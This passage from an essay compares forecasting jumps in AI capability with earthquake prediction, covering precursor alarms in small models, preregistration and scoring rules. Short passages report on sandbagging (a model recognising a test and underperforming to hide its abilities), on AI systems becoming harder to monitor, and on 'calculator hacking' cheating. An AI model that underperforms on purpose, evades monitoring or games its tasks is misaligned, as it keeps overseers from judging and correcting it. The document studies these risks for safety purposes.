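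AI developers can run experiments that no seismologist can. They can train the same small network many times, test smaller models before building a large one, measure everything inside a model, and pause while they investigate. Howe, for example, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points.

The ability was induction, which here means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same item earlier in the text. Other researchers had found that before this ability appears, part of the model learns to look back at the preceding item. Howe raised an alarm when a measure of this part passed a fixed level. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. Models with earlier alarms also gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the order matches exactly). A rule based on the training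 loss matched that correlation but gave only about 50 steps of notice, by which time the ability was already emerging.

Howe then froze the rule that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to new models. It was right for all ten models with a wider network and less repetitive training text, and for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

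Seismologists also have no equivalent of Howe's controls, which were models that could not learn to copy because their training text had no repetition or because they had too few layers. An equivalent would be a copy of the San Andreas fault that couldn't break. The alarm stayed off in all the controls until Howe designed a language in which looking back at the preceding item was useful for another reason. With that language, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn to copy.

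The fix was to require an early improvement in copying at the same time. With alarms suited to each language, 33 controls produced no false alarms. This is impressive, but by the same one-sided limit, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

The best argument that larger models will improve without large jumps is probably Google DeepMind's. When thousands of people are working on a technology, a breakthrough on one part of the problem usually leaves other parts limiting overall progress. Averages over many tests also tend to be predictable. One study that the DeepMind researchers cite predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. The researchers found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to above 90% on a task in one step, and the two they describe each involved about ten times more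 computing power. Their approach can tolerate some jumps, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general.

However, they expect progress to be smooth relative to computing power, data and research effort, not relative to time. If AI takes over much of the research, research effort could grow so fast that AI systems move through a smooth sequence of abilities within months. In that case, they expect to need AI's help with the monitoring too.

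AI forecasters may also benefit from a higher base rate. In the earlier example of a magnitude 6 earthquake, a signal with a gain of 50 would still be wrong 98% of the time because such earthquakes are rare. If a quarter of model releases are jumps, an alarm that catches half of them and goes off before a tenth of the other releases will be right 62.5% of the time, with a gain of only 2.5. But if just one release in 100 brings the ability people fear, the same alarm will be right about 5% of the time. Anyone quoting the reliability of an AI alarm should therefore say how common the event is.

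### The case that they will not

Barnett and Thiergart point out that precursor tasks can fail to give warning even if a company tests often. The easier ability and the dangerous one may appear together because they have a common cause, or the dangerous one may appear without the expected precursor.

A common cause is plausible because a better way of using a model can improve many abilities at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. It also finds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

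Howe's experiment doesn't settle this, because its small models resemble the glass beads in laboratory earthquake experiments. The models had two layers and learned artificial languages, and other researchers had already identified the precursor. Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that a leading company has only one run of its largest model and no controls. Companies don't share seismologists' problem of distance, since they can measure the inside of a large model directly. But they still lack repeated runs and still have to extrapolate from a simple system to a complicated one.

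Training methods also change. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each step alters the network, the gap between alarm and ability became about 2.3 times longer, so the fixed window would have failed. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which multiplies the number of training steps before the alarm by 1.11 to 1.36 to predict when the ability will appear. The rule was right for all five models in another blind test.

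The new rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window nearly 1,400 steps wide, yet the point at which the ability appeared in the original 30 models varied by only 1,750 steps. Seismologists at Parkfield have the advantage of not having to recalibrate for each earthquake, because the plates there move at about the same speed from one decade to the next.

A jump in ability may also be the first of its kind. Seismologists know what a magnitude 6 earthquake is and can count past ones, but an evaluator has no past cases of an ability that no model has yet had. The evaluator has to estimate a warning sign's hit rate from other abilities. This is like pooling earthquakes from different faults, but faults obey the same physics, while different abilities may not arise in the same way.

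Faults also do not react to being monitored. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model with harmful aims could recognise a test and do badly on it to hide what it can do. Even an accurate test before release might come too late for such a model, because the danger could begin during training or while the company uses the model internally.

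AI alarms are also harder to score because acting on them can change the outcome. Evacuating a town does not stop an earthquake, so the warning can still be checked. If a company stops training after an alarm, nobody learns whether a jump was coming. If it adds safeguards that prevent the harm, the alarm may look false.

The optimistic case seems stronger for abilities that developers understand well enough to break into steps and study in small models. It is much weaker for the first appearance of an unfamiliar ability, where being able to slow down is probably more useful than any particular precursor task.

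### What a testable claim must fix in advance

The disputes over earthquake precursors suggest what an AI developer should write down about a claimed warning sign before anyone builds the models that will be used to test it. The middle column of the table below gives an invented example about cyberattacks.

| Fix in advance | Example | What happened without it in seismology |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model completes at least 10 of 20 secret attack exercises without help, using the best available tools | Two years after the deadline, researchers were still defining the Parkfield earthquake |
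| Window | Any model that the company finishes training in the next six months | VAN's delay between signal and earthquake grew from hours to months |
| Threshold | An alarm if the current model completes 30% of a listed set of intermediate steps | Nobody knew what probability Parkfield's strain alerts implied |
| Comparison model | The trend in the same exercises over the previous year continues | Methods that exploited ordinary clustering looked skilful |
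| Scoring rule | A probability for every model, scored whether or not a jump follows | Evaluators reached opposite verdicts on the same VAN predictions |
| Action | After an alarm, the company restricts access and repeats the tests every month | Officials at L'Aquila had no agreed response to a small but raised risk |

The event in the example is an ability that testers can measure rather than an attack, because safeguards that prevented an attack would make a correct alarm look false. The company would also have to report every model it tested, including those it never released. The claim should include a rule, set in advance, that a case counts as unresolved if the company stops training because of an alarm.

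A suitable scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which adds up

$$\log p \ \text{ for each jump, and } \ \log(1-p) \ \text{ for each model without one}$$

where $p$ is the stated probability of a jump. The forecaster with the higher total gave more probability to what happened. In the twelve-release example, suppose one forecaster always says 25%, while another says 29% after an alarm and 20% otherwise. The actual outcomes are only about 6% more probable under the second forecaster's numbers, even though those numbers came from the same twelve releases.

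OpenAI has already run a similar test on another question, how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often users would encounter 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On a public research registry, they recorded the categories, the statistical tests and a measurement period from 7 to 21 days after release. They also named a simple rival forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

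Williams and colleagues' method did better than the rival in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. For "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues point out that among the categories whose rates changed by at least half, their method did better in 8 of 11. That is encouraging, because big changes matter most, but nobody could have identified those categories before the release.

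The registration also shows that the team revised its predictions after the release, but before it had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors that had favoured its own method. The method beat a forecast based on difficult test prompts, but Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The study is still a good template, though it does not address jumps in capability, and the researchers warn that its findings may not hold when models gain new ways to act.

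Others have proposed parts of the same discipline:

- Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests judging how well people understand new AI systems by asking them to predict test results before running the tests.
- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. Full marks require them to say whether they registered this in advance, in public or with a credible third party.
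- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether evaluators publicly registered a plan before building the test.
- *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its methods on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would count, and then applied them to six models released afterwards.

These remain voluntary, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the places where AI researchers publish do not require them to register experiments beforehand.

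A company can agree on how to respond to a crisis even if nobody can forecast its date. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends thresholds that determine who must act and how, and preparations that would help in many possible futures. This fits the experience at Parkfield, where the state's plan for warning the counties worked well on the night of a false alarm.

None of these proposals would create a shared testing centre like seismology's CSEP. Building one for AI would be harder, because the most important tests involve models that companies have not released. The outside auditors Kaplan wants inside the companies could do some of such a centre's work, if the companies let them record false alarms.
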